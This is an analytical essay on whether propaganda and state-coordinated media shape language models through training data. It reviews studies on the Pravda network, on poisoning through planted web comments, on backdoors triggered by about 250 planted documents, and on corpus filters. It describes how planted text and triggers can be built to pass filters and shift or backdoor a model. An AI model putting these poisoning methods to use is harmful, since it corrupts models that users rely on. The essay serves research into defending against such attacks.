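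### How search results became "training data"

Most of the chatbots in these audits could search the web, so their false answers may have come from retrieval rather than training data. In some cases the dates practically rule out training. For example, one chatbot in NewsGuard's audit cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025, two weeks before NewsGuard published its report.

The opening sentence of NewsGuard's report accurately refers to the chatbots' "retrieved data", but the report later describes grooming as a way of saturating training data. Journalists then dropped the distinction between the two, as in Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025).

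*TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual model, gives the Pravda network's apparent aim of flooding training data as a reason for "extra-special filtering" of Russian-language text in the model's corpus. The developers dropped the Pravda sites, which is easy to defend because the sites are copies from one operator. But the network's unproven intentions are weak grounds for filtering a whole language more strictly. The developers also argue that most Russian-language web text comes from inside Russia and its legal system, and this argument doesn't depend on the Pravda network.

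### What the archive holds and what a model remembered

In April 2026, the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), part of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, looked for the network's text in a source of training data. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* describes a search of Common Crawl, a web archive where developers get training data, for pages from the English-language Pravda site. The archive held 37 of these pages in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later.

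The first number means that Common Crawl had picked up almost nothing from the network's English site in the year when the network reportedly published 3.6 million articles, so the chatbots that NewsGuard tested in early 2025 can hardly have learned much from the site through Common Crawl. Developers with their own crawlers may have collected more, and the count leaves out the network's other languages. The second number means that models trained from 2026 onwards could have learned from a good deal of the site's content, if their developers' filters let it through.

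Propaganda can also reach training data indirectly, through Wikipedia. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*, an investigation with the research group CheckFirst, found Wikipedia articles that cite Pravda pages as sources. A blocklist of Pravda domains would not filter out a claim that a Wikipedia editor had already put into an article.

DFRLab next tried to find out what a model had absorbed. Its researchers gave the first sentence of a known article to Llama 3.1 405B Base, a very large model that Meta released without post-training, to see whether it would write the rest. The model's training text stops in December 2023, before most of the Pravda material existed, so they had to test older propaganda.

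The clearest result concerned a January 2023 article by RT, the Russian state broadcaster, about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times that year, and Llama reproduced it almost word for word. This would be very hard to explain unless the article, or a copy of it, was in the training data. But RT publishes under its own name and didn't need to disguise anything for a crawler to find it. This is therefore a case of open state media, which a study in *Nature* has examined separately.

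The researchers could not get Llama to reproduce any text from Doppelgänger, a long-running Russian influence operation, even though Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 pages from one of its sites. DFRLab concludes that being in the archive does not guarantee being in the training data. That is surely true, since Meta filters the data it uses, but the test can't show that filtering was the reason. Models tend to reproduce text that was repeated many times in training, and Llama may have been trained on the Doppelgänger pages once or twice without memorising them.

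Recitation is also poor evidence that a model's answers favor the claims in the text. Llama could complete a press release for a Chinese state television documentary and recall the phone numbers of public relations firms. A model that can recite the RT article may also have been trained on rebuttals of it, and DFRLab did not measure which side its answers about the laboratories favored. DFRLab's statement that the Pravda pages will "almost certainly skew future LLM responses" is a prediction, and testing it requires experiments in which researchers control what goes into the corpus.

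### Planted comments

Propagandists can plant text on websites they don't own, because many pages let readers comment. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a planted comment would end up in a training corpus. They replaced the real comments on saved pages from Common Crawl with planted ones and ran the pages through the tools used for Olmo 3, without posting anything on real sites.

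They needed three numbers. Of about 182,000 pages, 3.4% had comments. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Of the pages that still contained one, 5.5% passed the filters. The chance that a randomly chosen page ends up carrying a planted comment into the corpus is the product:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13%.

In other words, out of 100,000 pages, 3,400 have comments, about 2,440 keep them through extraction, and about 134 reach the corpus.

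This figure is probably too high for a real campaign. It counts every page with comments as open to the attacker, although fewer than a quarter of such pages in the paper's survey accepted comments without an account. It also leaves out spam protection that runs on a site's server and can't be seen in a saved page. Other developers' filters may be stricter or looser than the ones Graf and colleagues tested.

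Pages with ordinary comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, against 5.5% for pages with planted ones, a difference that Graf and colleagues do not consider significant. This comparison is more useful than the 0.13% figure for judging who gets filtered out. The filters discard about 13 of every 14 pages with sincere comments, and only a slightly larger share of pages with propaganda. They score the page as a whole, and what they measure has little to do with why someone wrote a comment.

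Some developers also use a model to paraphrase web pages before training. In a test, about 1% of planted gibberish survived paraphrasing, but 65% of the planted claims did. That makes sense because a paraphrase is supposed to keep a page's meaning, including its claims. Paraphrasing would also preserve the schoolteacher's argument.

Graf and colleagues then trained models to see whether planted text had any effect. For each of three pairs of rival companies (Citroen and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, Pfizer and Moderna), they planted text that favoured one company. Afterwards they measured how often the model assigned a higher probability to a sentence praising the favoured company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. An unpoisoned model did so slightly more than half the time. The table gives the change in this rate, in percentage points, when planted text made up 0.1% of the corpus.

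| Model size (parameters) | Shift after pretraining | Shift after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 |

The planted text changed base models of every size. Post-training on clean data then removed most of the effect, and nearly all of it in the two largest models. With a hundredth as much planted text, 0.001% of the corpus, the largest base model still moved by 11 points, about two of which remained after post-training.

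The results in the last column do not establish that commercial models, which are far larger, are safe. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, which used models of up to seven billion parameters, some of the effect outlasted post-training. Also, a model starts with almost no preference between two car makers, whereas it has already been trained on a huge amount of text about the war in Ukraine that leans in some direction.

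### What 250 documents can do

The Pravda network's share of training data may be the wrong measure of its potential effect. The 40,000 English Pravda pages would be about 0.000016% of the documents that Olmo 3's developers started from, about one-sixtieth of the smallest share Graf and colleagues tried. But in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the effect of poisoning in their experiments depended on the number of planted documents, regardless of how much clean text surrounded them.

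Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in each corpus to create a backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish when it read a trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the planted documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

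This result is widely cited, including by DFRLab, which says it shows that 250 malicious documents can "compromise the answers" of very large models. Souly and colleagues showed something much narrower. Someone who asked one of their models about a war without typing the trigger would get the answer the model would have given anyway. So although the archive now holds 160 times as many English Pravda pages as those 250 documents, the result doesn't show that these pages change models' ordinary answers.

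So few documents were enough, probably because the trigger was a string that almost never occurs in ordinary text. The model could learn what should follow it only from the planted documents, and more clean text could not weaken their effect because none of it was about the trigger. By contrast, an article claiming that Ukraine started the war competes with an enormous number of pages that describe the Russian invasion.

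Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive realistic post-training, and they leave open whether more complex behaviour would take more documents. In a second experiment, they used a backdoor that switched the model from English to German, and further training on clean text gradually weakened it.

Some subjects, such as Volnoye and the schoolteacher's famine, do resemble a trigger because hardly anyone has written about them. If a ministry's 400 sites supply nearly everything the corpus contains about that famine, a few hundred pages might be enough, because little other text would offset them. This would be the training equivalent of a data void. *Layer of Truth* (2025) offers some indirect support. The researchers took models that already knew simple facts and trained them further on text containing false versions, so that a model that had correctly answered "puck"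 began to answer "ball". The same amount of false text overturned some facts more easily than others. At the heaviest dose, the models' preference shifted visibly after about 100,000 tokens, in sudden steps rather than gradually.

None of these experiments, though, planted a contested historical claim.

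## Is openly published state media a form of poisoning?

Most government propaganda is much more open than the Pravda network. A state news agency publishes lawfully, under its own name, for human readers, and web crawlers collect its articles along with everything else. If those articles shift a model's answers towards the government's account, the result is what a poisoner would want, even though nobody has attacked the model.

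The best evidence that this happens is *State media control influences large language models*, by Waight, Yang and colleagues, published in *Nature* in May 2026. It reports six studies, five of them on China. The researchers use the term "state-coordinated media" for news text that a government scripts or directs and that many outlets then publish. They avoid "propaganda" because people use that word to discredit media they oppose. Their collection combines 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought, with 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that some of the team had earlier traced to central government scripts. The app's purpose is public, but the source of the newspaper articles was harder to see. Commercial papers printed them as well as party ones, so someone who read the same account in three papers had no easy way to know that one office wrote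 it.

### What the six studies found

| What the researchers did | Main result | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Searched the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training corpus, for passages shared with state-coordinated media | 3.1 million documents (1.64%) matched, and up to 24% of those naming leaders or institutions | Descriptive |
| Gave commercial models the first half of phrases typical of state-coordinated media | The models completed 3–10% of them almost word for word | Indirect evidence of what the models trained on |
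| Trained an open model, Llama 2 13B, on more Chinese text | After 6,400 scripted articles, its answer was more pro-government than the original model's in nearly 80% of comparisons | Causal, for that model |
| Asked commercial models the same questions in Chinese and in English | Human judges rated GPT-3.5's Chinese answer as more favourable to China in 75.3% of comparisons | Causal for the language of the question, correlational for state media |
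| Repeated this with questions from real users | All four models favoured China more in Chinese | As above |
| Compared local-language and English answers about 37 countries | The less free a country's press, the more the local-language answers favoured its government | Correlational |

The corpus search found official text well beyond government and news sites. Only 12.2% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The ten sites with the most matches included those of a biotech company and a machinery manufacturer, as well as a site for reading novels. Most matches were partial, with official passages mixed with other material.

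One widely repeated figure from this search is too high. *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the team's summary for general readers in Good Authority, reports 41 times as much state text as Chinese-language Wikipedia text. That comparison counts state text wherever it appears, but counts Wikipedia text only at Wikipedia's own web address. When the researchers searched for Wikipedia's text the same way, the ratio was about 12.

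CulturaX is only one corpus, and commercial developers don't publish theirs, so the researchers tested whether models could complete official phrases. A model that can do so was probably trained on the phrase, but ordinary Chinese websites repeat such phrases too, so its training data need not include any state articles. The researchers also got models to reproduce some three-sentence passages from scripted articles, which is better evidence that the training data included state media. *Memorization Evidence*, a page on the team's website, reports higher completion rates for models from 2026. Part of that rise may come from a change of method, since the researchers instructed only the newer models to continue the text without commenting on it.

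The training experiment is the only one of the six in which the researchers changed a model's training data. They chose Llama 2 because it had been trained on very little Chinese. They trained one copy on scripted news, another on unscripted news from state-controlled papers with similar topics and dates, and a third on general Chinese web pages from which they had removed anything resembling state-coordinated text. All three then went through the same post-training in English. The original model answered yes when asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered that "China is a democratic country". The other two sets of text also made the model's answers more favourable to the government, but less so. The copies differed only in their training text, so the scripted news must have caused the extra shift.

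That result doesn't measure how large the effect is in a commercial model. The 80% figure is how often an answer was more favourable, even if only slightly. The team also trained the model on the scripted articles last, and later training tends to have more influence. When they translated the post-training examples into Chinese, the effect shrank. This suggests the effect is smaller in commercial systems, though probably not zero.

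For the commercial models, the researchers could vary only the language of the question. The human judges saw both answers in the same language, so they could not tell which was originally in Chinese. On questions unrelated to China, they picked the Chinese answer 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance. The language of the question clearly matters, but state control is only one way in which Chinese text differs from English. People may write more warmly about their own country, or English-language journalists may be harsher about China.

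The 37-country comparison helps answer this objection. If national warmth explained the gap, answers in Swedish would favour Sweden much as answers in Turkmen favour Turkmenistan. But in the countries with the freest press, local-language answers were about as favourable as English ones or slightly less so. When the researchers asked about the United States and China in the same local languages, the link with press freedom mostly disappeared. A general weakness in small languages is unlikely to produce that result. Countries without a free press differ from the others in many ways, so this remains a correlation, but state control is the most likely explanation.

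The team has since repeated the comparisons on models from 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. *Model Audit* reports that every model tested still favours China more in Chinese than in English, and *Cross-National Audit* finds the same link with press freedom. A small gap between languages does not show that a model is balanced. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model whose developer is subject to Chinese rules on training data, had a small gap because its English answers were already strongly pro-government.

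NewsGuard also found a language gap for outright falsehoods. It tested eleven chatbots in both languages on ten false claims spread by Chinese state media or pro-China social media users, and reported that Mandarin speakers are far more likely to be exposed to such claims. But some of the chatbots search the web, so the difference may come from search results.

### What deletion would leave

*TildeOpen LLM* describes dropping the Pravda sites from the training data and also removing Russian-language pages on certain topics. It argues that these pages mostly carry one state-endorsed view, because the law suppresses the alternatives, and that a model trained on them would absorb anti-LGBT hate speech and justifications for the war.

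They are probably right about the cause, but deletion can't undo it. If a government has already removed the competing accounts from the web, a developer who deletes the official account is left with none. A filter that works by topic can also remove the few dissenting pages that got through, unless somebody exempts them.

Deletion is also hard to carry out. A blocklist of Chinese government and news sites would miss almost nine-tenths of the matching documents in CulturaX. Matching the text itself would catch more, but it requires a collection of the scripts to compare against, and it would discard whole pages that contain only a few official paragraphs. Some of the deleted text would be plain fact, such as who held which office. A model also has to learn a government's position to describe it.

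A corpus might still be slanted even if a search found and removed all the state-coordinated text. The third copy of Llama 2 was trained only on web pages that did not match such text, and its answers still became more favourable to the government. One answer described China's electoral system as "a multi-party system". Censorship presumably shaped those pages too. But Llama 2 was so weak in Chinese that almost any Chinese text might have shifted its answers, so this evidence is only suggestive.

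The best argument for deletion is that text in other languages can fill the gap. Llama 2 was trained on very little Chinese, so when it called China an autocracy, it must have learned that mostly from English. If foreigners have written about a subject at length, removing state text may let their accounts shape the model's answers, along with their assumptions and blind spots. But removing it would not recover accounts of the schoolteacher's famine if they were all written in one language and the government took them down.

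### Weighting, labels and added sources

A developer can keep official text but give it less weight in training. Suppose 995 pages about a famine repeat the official death toll and five dispute it. If each official page counts for a tenth as much, the ratio falls from 199 to 1 to about 20 to 1. This keeps the facts in the official pages, and the developer can easily adjust the weight later. But if censors have removed all five dissenting pages, no choice of weights helps, because every remaining page repeats the official toll.

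Labels would address a different problem: readers of a model's answer can't see where it came from. In Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026), Brandon Stewart, one of the *Nature* team, said, "Large language models separate the message from the messenger." A developer could begin each document with a line naming its publisher and any government that controls it, so that the model might learn who makes which claims. Post-training would then have to teach the model to pass this on to users. Labelling has the same weakness as a blocklist, since most of the official text in CulturaX is on sites with no known connection to the state, such as the biotech company's page, which would be labelled with the company's name.

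Only adding sources can restore a missing account. *Nature*'s findings suggest that these sources should be in the affected language, because the scripted text had its strongest effect on answers in Chinese and in languages with similar writing systems. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models answer questions about Taiwan's sovereignty, proposes balancing Chinese-language sources from inside and outside the People's Republic. This would be difficult because the People's Republic has about 60 times Taiwan's population, and Taiwan's strict copyright law makes its text harder to use. State media, by contrast, is usually free to read. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, reports that most major Western news sites block AI companies' crawlers because those companies don't pay for access (FDD, 2026).

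Developers could add translated text and exiles' accounts that never appeared at home, but no one can add what people were too afraid to write down. Someone must also choose which translations and accounts to include, and exiles have their own politics and funders. Radio Free Asia, which published uncensored news in Chinese for decades, depended on US government money. A developer who adds its archive while giving less weight to Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, needs a better reason than state funding, since both outlets received it.

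A better corpus would also leave some failures unfixed. Fortune (2026) describes tests of ten commercial models by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions. American models sometimes behaved as though the speech restrictions of countries such as China and Thailand applied to users elsewhere. The Board calls this "censorship-by-proxy", and a model can do it even if its training data covers the censored account thoroughly.

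The most promising combination seems to be adding sources and then adjusting the weights, while deleting exact copies. But the *Nature* experiments measured only the effect of training a model on more state text, and did not test any of these remedies.

### Two answers

People who call state media poison usually argue from its effects. Hendrix (2026), in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*, quotes NewsGuard's McKenzie Sadeghi on a "polluted information ecosystem" and tells readers to expect chatbots to parrot propaganda. Waight and colleagues are more careful, calling the mechanism "conceptually similar to training data poisoning" but noting that it does not require intent. A government that floods the web with its own account and censors others changes the corpus as an attacker would, and more thoroughly than most attackers could.

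The argument against calling it poisoning is that the security definition requires intent. The scripted articles date from 2012 to 2022, and ChatGPT appeared only in the last weeks of that period, so their writers were almost certainly writing for people. The researchers say in Good Authority that they have no evidence that governments deliberately tried to influence models in the past. If influence without intent counted as poisoning, every institution that publishes a lot would be poisoning models.

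The second answer is better, because calling openly published state media "poisoning" would be a false accusation. The word also suggests the wrong remedy. Removing planted text returns a corpus to roughly what it was before the attack, but a censored web has no clean earlier state to return to. Developers can reject the word and still curate the corpus. If hundreds of newspapers print the same script, they are really one source, which is reason enough to count them once.

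However, if a ministry read the *Nature* paper and ordered more free articles so that chatbots would repeat them, that would be belief manipulation, even if the ministry put its name on every page.

### The same rule in a democracy

A developer should be able to apply whatever rule it adopts for Xinhua to material from its own country. The blog flyingpenguin argues that the paper's criteria fit American national narratives just as well, citing flattering accounts of George Washington as its example.

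A rule against text that governments write or fund would be far too broad. It would cover the BBC, official war histories, parliamentary debates and Mr Justice Gray's judgment against David Irving. It would also cover public health advice, which seems to influence models in a similar way, though few people would want a developer to delete it for that reason. Waight and colleagues concluded from a small study of 41 vaccination schedules from more than 59 countries that institutions other than state media can affect models' answers, especially in languages spoken mainly in one country.

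A narrower rule could target official text that newspapers print as their own. It would cover the Chinese scripts, but also a British ministry's press release that a local paper copies without attribution. The two may look identical in a corpus, even though the British editor, unlike the Chinese editors, could have rejected the text or printed a critic's reply beside it.

That suggests a rule of giving official accounts less weight where the state punishes people for contradicting them. The rule would not affect most public broadcasting, but it would apply to a democracy's wartime censorship. It still needs an exception. Germany punishes Holocaust denial, but German text about the Holocaust is not suspect, because historians in countries without such laws have examined the evidence and reached the same conclusion. A developer would have to check, for each subject, whether scholars beyond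 the government's reach agree with its account.

The *Nature* results give some support for treating free and unfree countries differently, since the local-language tilt was absent where the press was freest. But they are less informative about the countries whose text dominates most corpora. The 37 languages don't include English, because its speakers are spread over too many countries. The researchers also compared Chinese and English answers about Britain and the United States and found no clear pattern. But those questions were mostly about institutions and leaders, and the comparison would miss a patriotic story that writers in both languages repeat.

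Somebody must also decide which countries count as unfree. The study used scores from Reporters Without Borders, a private press freedom group based in Paris, averaged over 2022 and 2023. Those scores put India in the lowest category with Turkmenistan and Vietnam, while Japan, Poland and Greece are two categories higher, in "problematic". A developer who relied on the scores to mark down official text from the lowest category would therefore mark down text from India, the world's most populous democracy, because of a private organisation's rating.

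## What do developers' filters remove, and who sets the rules?

Most of the rules developers use to filter a corpus concern the form of a page, such as its length, punctuation and repetition. Hardly any target poisoning, and developers rarely consult a press freedom score or anything like it. Filters therefore mostly remove contested text for reasons unrelated to its claims, though the people who write the rules still affect which accounts stay in the corpus.

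*Olmo 3* gives an exact count for the first round of filtering, before deduplication and quality scoring.

| What the rule drops | Share of all pages removed | Who set the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Pages that are very short or very long | 40.4% | Engineers, following an earlier corpus |
| Pages with too many symbols or too few letters | 22.1% | The same |
| Pages that repeat themselves | 12.5% | The same |
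| Pages with too many odd sentences, such as ones full of capitals | 3.7% | Engineers on another corpus, MADLAD-400 |
| Pages left nearly empty once number-heavy lines and stock phrases are cut | 2.8% | Engineers, adapting earlier rules |
| Pages not in English | 2.4% | Engineers, using a ready-made detector |
| Pages on blocked sites | 0.9% | The keeper of an outside list, and engineers |

Of these rules, only the site list depends on where a page was published. It removed less than 1% of pages, and the length rule removed about 45 times as many.

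### Lists of sites and words

The Olmo 3 team took its site list from two earlier corpora, FineWeb and RefinedWeb. RefinedWeb's developers, at the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, had started from a list of about 4.6 million sites hosted by a university in Toulouse. According to *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022), Fabrice Prigent updates that list two or three times a week, and schools typically use it to control which sites pupils can open.

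Almost 99% of the blocklist entries that RefinedWeb's developers used are adult sites, and most of the rest are phishing sites. The category closest to a political judgement, "agressif", covers hate and racism and has 390 entries. Somebody chose its sites, probably with classrooms in mind, and later developers adopted those choices.

*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes how the developers checked the list by running it on 832 million pages and looking by hand at every address that matched more than 4,000 times. They unblocked the harmless sites they found, including pop-culture news sites and blogging platforms. Focusing on frequent matches was sensible because fewer than 100 wrongly blocked sites accounted for much of the text that the list removed. But a small site would never reach 4,000 matches, so this check would not find the schoolteacher's site if it were on the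 list by mistake.

The same developers also blocked Wikipedia, Reddit and about a dozen other well-known sources. They wanted to show how well a model could do on ordinary web pages alone and to make it easy for others to add those sources later, and had no objection to the sources themselves.

Lists of banned words are cruder. Google researchers built C4, an influential corpus, from a 2019 crawl and dropped any page containing a word from a list of "bad words". The list is associated with the stock-photo company Shutterstock and contains mostly sexual vocabulary. When Jesse Dodge and colleagues audited C4 in 2021, they found that this filter had disproportionately removed text by and about minorities. It removed 42% of the pages that read as African American English, compared with about 6% of those in white-aligned English. It also removed harmless writing by gay people and sex educators.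 Such a list is a serious problem for some kinds of history, since a survivor can hardly describe wartime sexual violence without using words on it.

The audit seems to have changed practice. RefinedWeb's developers cited it when they decided to look for banned words only in a page's address, not its text, because C4's method had removed legal and medical pages. They also required two matches for milder words such as "escort". Olmo 3's developers likewise apply their banned words to addresses.

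### Rules about form

DeepMind's engineers wrote many of the rules on length, symbols and repetition for MassiveText, the corpus behind a 2021 model called Gopher. RefinedWeb's developers adopted them, the developers of a corpus called DCLM took them from RefinedWeb, and Olmo 3's developers followed DCLM. FineWeb, a corpus from the AI company Hugging Face, also uses MassiveText's rules, with the original cut-offs. A few engineers at one company therefore set standards that several supposedly independent corpora share.

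Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, explain how they added rules of their own. They took two versions of an old crawl, one of which had produced better models, and compared them on more than 50 statistics. Where the versions differed, they looked at the graphs and picked a cut-off. This gave them 16 candidate rules. They tested each by training small models on the filtered text, and kept the three that most improved the models' scores on standard tests. FineWeb drops a page if:

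- no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation
- at least 10% of its characters are in repeated lines
- at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters.

Together these rules removed about 22% of the text and raised the average score by about 1%. They are good at catching menus and product listings, but they would also catch a memorial page that lists famine victims one name per line with no full stops.

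One of Olmo 3's rules deletes lines that contain too many digits, so it might remove the table of burials by parish and year from the schoolteacher's essay but keep the sentences around it. The model would then train on her conclusion without her evidence, which would make her look more careless than she is.

Both FineWeb and Olmo 3 filter by language with a small detector that estimates the probability that a page is in English, and they drop the page if the estimate is below 65%. The 2.4% in the table for this filter depends on when the filter ran. RefinedWeb's developers found that only 58% of the Common Crawl pages they processed were in English, but Olmo 3's developers ran the detector late because it is slow, and by then the other rules, which engineers had tuned on English prose, had evidently removed most of the foreign-language pages.

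Such detectors also miss some English from certain parts of the world. Li Lucy and colleagues (2024) found this when they ran ten common filters on the "about" pages of millions of websites, where authors describe who they are and where they live. Nobody intended this, but an argument by a historian in Lagos may be less likely to get into an English corpus than the same argument by a historian in Leeds.

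### What a quality classifier rewards

A quality classifier then filters the pages that pass these rules, and it can remove far more of what is left. It learns from examples of good text and ordinary text, and the choice of examples matters most.

OpenAI described an early quality filter in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on GPT-3. The filter's good examples came from Wikipedia, books and WebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Its ordinary examples were unfiltered web pages. Some low-scoring pages got through because the filter chose pages partly at random.

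Suchin Gururangan and colleagues (2022) built a similar filter and tested it on articles from American high school newspapers. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their finding that such filters favour text from wealthy, educated, urban areas. Gururangan's team also scored news sites that fact-checkers had rated, and found that the filter did not reliably separate accurate outlets from inaccurate ones. This second result matters more for contested history, because people easily assume that "quality" includes accuracy.

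Newer classifiers use different examples. The one in *DataComp-LM* (2024), the paper on DCLM, learned from about 400,000 documents, half of them good and half ordinary. The good half came from OpenHermes 2.5, a set of instructions and answers mostly written by AI models, and from popular answers on Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The ordinary half was a random sample of web pages.

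The classifier runs on fastText, a program that represents each word as a list of numbers. In simplified form, the score of a page with *n* words is:

score = σ(*b* + *w* · (*v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*ₙ) / *n*)

The formula averages *v*₁ to *v*ₙ, the lists of numbers for the page's words. The weights *w* and *b*, which the classifier learned from the examples, measure how typical that average is of good text, and σ turns the result into a score between 0 and 1. DCLM's developers kept the highest-scoring 10% of pages.

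The score is based on an average over all the words, so one word hardly affects it. If the schoolteacher changed her death toll from 30,000 to 90,000 throughout, her score would barely move. The classifier can't detect a false claim in fluent prose or penalise her for contradicting the official history.

DCLM's classifier does respond to style. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) points out that DCLM's good examples are mostly instructions and answers to questions rather than encyclopedic or book-style prose. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) rebuilt the classifier and found well-written, informative texts among the pages that the classifier gave no chance of being good. The paper suggests that the classifier may have learned to treat the news-article format as a sign of low quality, since news articles are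 common among its ordinary training examples and rare among the good ones. If so, it would be unreliable on recent history, much of which exists only as news reports.

Classifiers can also learn preferences that nobody would defend. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025), a classifier trained on a different set of good examples preferred short texts. The preference persisted when the researchers filtered the good examples by length, and went away only when they chose similarly short ordinary examples.

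Olmo 3's developers used DCLM's examples and added two collections of chatbot conversations. But they ranked each page only against others on the same topic, so an essay about politics was compared with other political pages, not with programming tutorials. This protects topics from being filtered out, but not unusual ways of writing about them.

The schoolteacher could probably raise her score by rewriting her essay as a simple answer to "How many people died in the famine?" The ministry could do the same, and it is more likely to know that the classifier exists. The DCLM and Olmo 3 classifiers are public, and Graf and colleagues assume in their study of planted comments that an attacker can run such tools while drafting.

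### When a model does the grading

FineWeb-Edu is a smaller corpus selected from FineWeb using a language model's judgements. Penedo's team had Llama 3, Meta's model, grade 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. Their prompt focused on primary and middle school pupils so that the grades would not simply favour technical papers. Running Llama 3 on the whole corpus would have cost too much, so they trained a much smaller model to imitate its grades and kept pages with a grade of at least 3.

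The developers checked the small model against more of Llama's grades rather than teachers' grades, so the check shows that the model reproduces Llama's grades well, but not that it recognises good educational writing.

*EngGPT2* (2026) reports that a cut-off of 3 removes about 92% of FineWeb, and describes a new model that used the remaining text. Small changes to the cut-off greatly affect how much text is kept. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the paper on Olmo 3's predecessor, reports that a minimum grade of 3 kept 5.8% of the developers' web pages and a minimum of 2 kept 20.3%. DCLM's classifier, with a fairly loose cut-off, kept 65.6%.

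The two classifiers also rate different sites highly. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) compared the 1,000 sites that supplied the most high-quality pages according to each classifier, and found only 368 on both lists. *Nemotron-CC* therefore combined classifiers, which let in more kinds of page. The small overlap suggests that what counts as "quality" depends mainly on the purposes of whoever trained the classifier.

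FineWeb-Edu contains a larger share of pages on "History, Culture, Politics" than FineWeb, and a smaller share on business, entertainment and travel. But a grader that scores pages on their value to pupils will probably rate a textbook chapter on the famine higher than a detailed argument about burial registers. In a country where the ministry writes the textbooks, that would favour the official toll, even though Llama 3 has no stake in the dispute and was not prompted to assess it.

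### Test scores as the final judge

Engineers chose the examples, the prompts and the cut-offs, but they mostly settled disagreements by test scores. DCLM's developers tried Wikipedia as the model of good text and got an average score of 35.7 on their main set of tests. Their mixture of AI-written answers and Reddit posts scored 41.0. Keeping 15% or 20% of pages instead of 10% lowered the score, so they kept 10%. Adding Wikipedia, books and other respected sources to the filtered web pages also slightly lowered the average.

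Choosing filters by test scores is a fair way to build a capable model, and more open than following an engineer's taste. It also means nobody has to defend a particular exclusion. But most of the test questions have agreed answers, in subjects such as school science and common sense. Removing every dissenting account of a provincial famine would not lower the scores, so the developers would have no reason to notice.

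Filtering by score also does little to protect against bias that the tests don't measure. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, 2025) found similar ratios of left-leaning to right-leaning documents in Olmo 3's main corpus and in the more heavily filtered one it was trained on next.

### Safety filters

Safety filters come closer to selecting text by what it says. *Dolma* (2024), the paper on an earlier corpus from the institute behind Olmo 3, describes filters for toxic text that can remove all or part of a page. They were trained on Jigsaw, a collection of online comments that people had labelled for abuse. The labellers therefore helped decide what the filters remove, though they were judging online arguments and not works of history. The first-round rules for Olmo 3's web pages include no such filter.

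The developers screened the academic PDFs in Olmo 3's corpus for private information. They used Gemma 3, a Google model, to check whether each document linked sensitive details to a particular person, and then to identify the type of document. They were guided by whether people normally publish that type of document. This step removed 4.9% of the PDFs. The rule works well for bank statements, but leaked prison registers that list names and birthplaces are also not intended for publication, and historians of repression depend on such records.

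Two recent audits suggest that the problems Dodge found persist. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran seven filters on web pages that mention real people. The Shutterstock list removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. The paper's conclusion that filtering affects women most is true of that list and of the filters for abusive language, but two quality filters removed far more text and a larger share of the mentions of men. The one modelled on WebText removed 44.6% of the mentions of Western men and 33.1% of those of Western women. An audit of safety filters alone will therefore miss most of the loss and may misjudge which gender loses more.

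In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) examined four safety filters. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, the Shutterstock list flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning people who are not transgender. It flagged 99.3% of those mentioning Central Americans. Two trained classifiers flagged only 8.1% and 0.4% of the same sentences, so the list was probably matching a few particular words.

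The researchers then asked two linguistics students to review 500 sentences, and the students would have kept 88.5% of those the filters had flagged. This figure is not a reliable estimate of the filters' general error rate, because the sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, and the two students often disagreed with each other. Still, it suggests that people who read each sentence would delete far fewer than automatic rules do.

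None of the four filters looks for political content. That could change if developers also filtered training data with guardrails, the models that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs while people are using it. One guardrail, Qwen3Guard from the Chinese company Alibaba, has a category for politically sensitive topics. When Stranisci and colleagues ran it on sentences that all four filters had passed, that category made up 22.8% of its flags. A developer who used it to clean a training corpus would be adopting Alibaba's view of which topics are sensitive, perhaps without having thought about it.

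### Rewriting instead of removing

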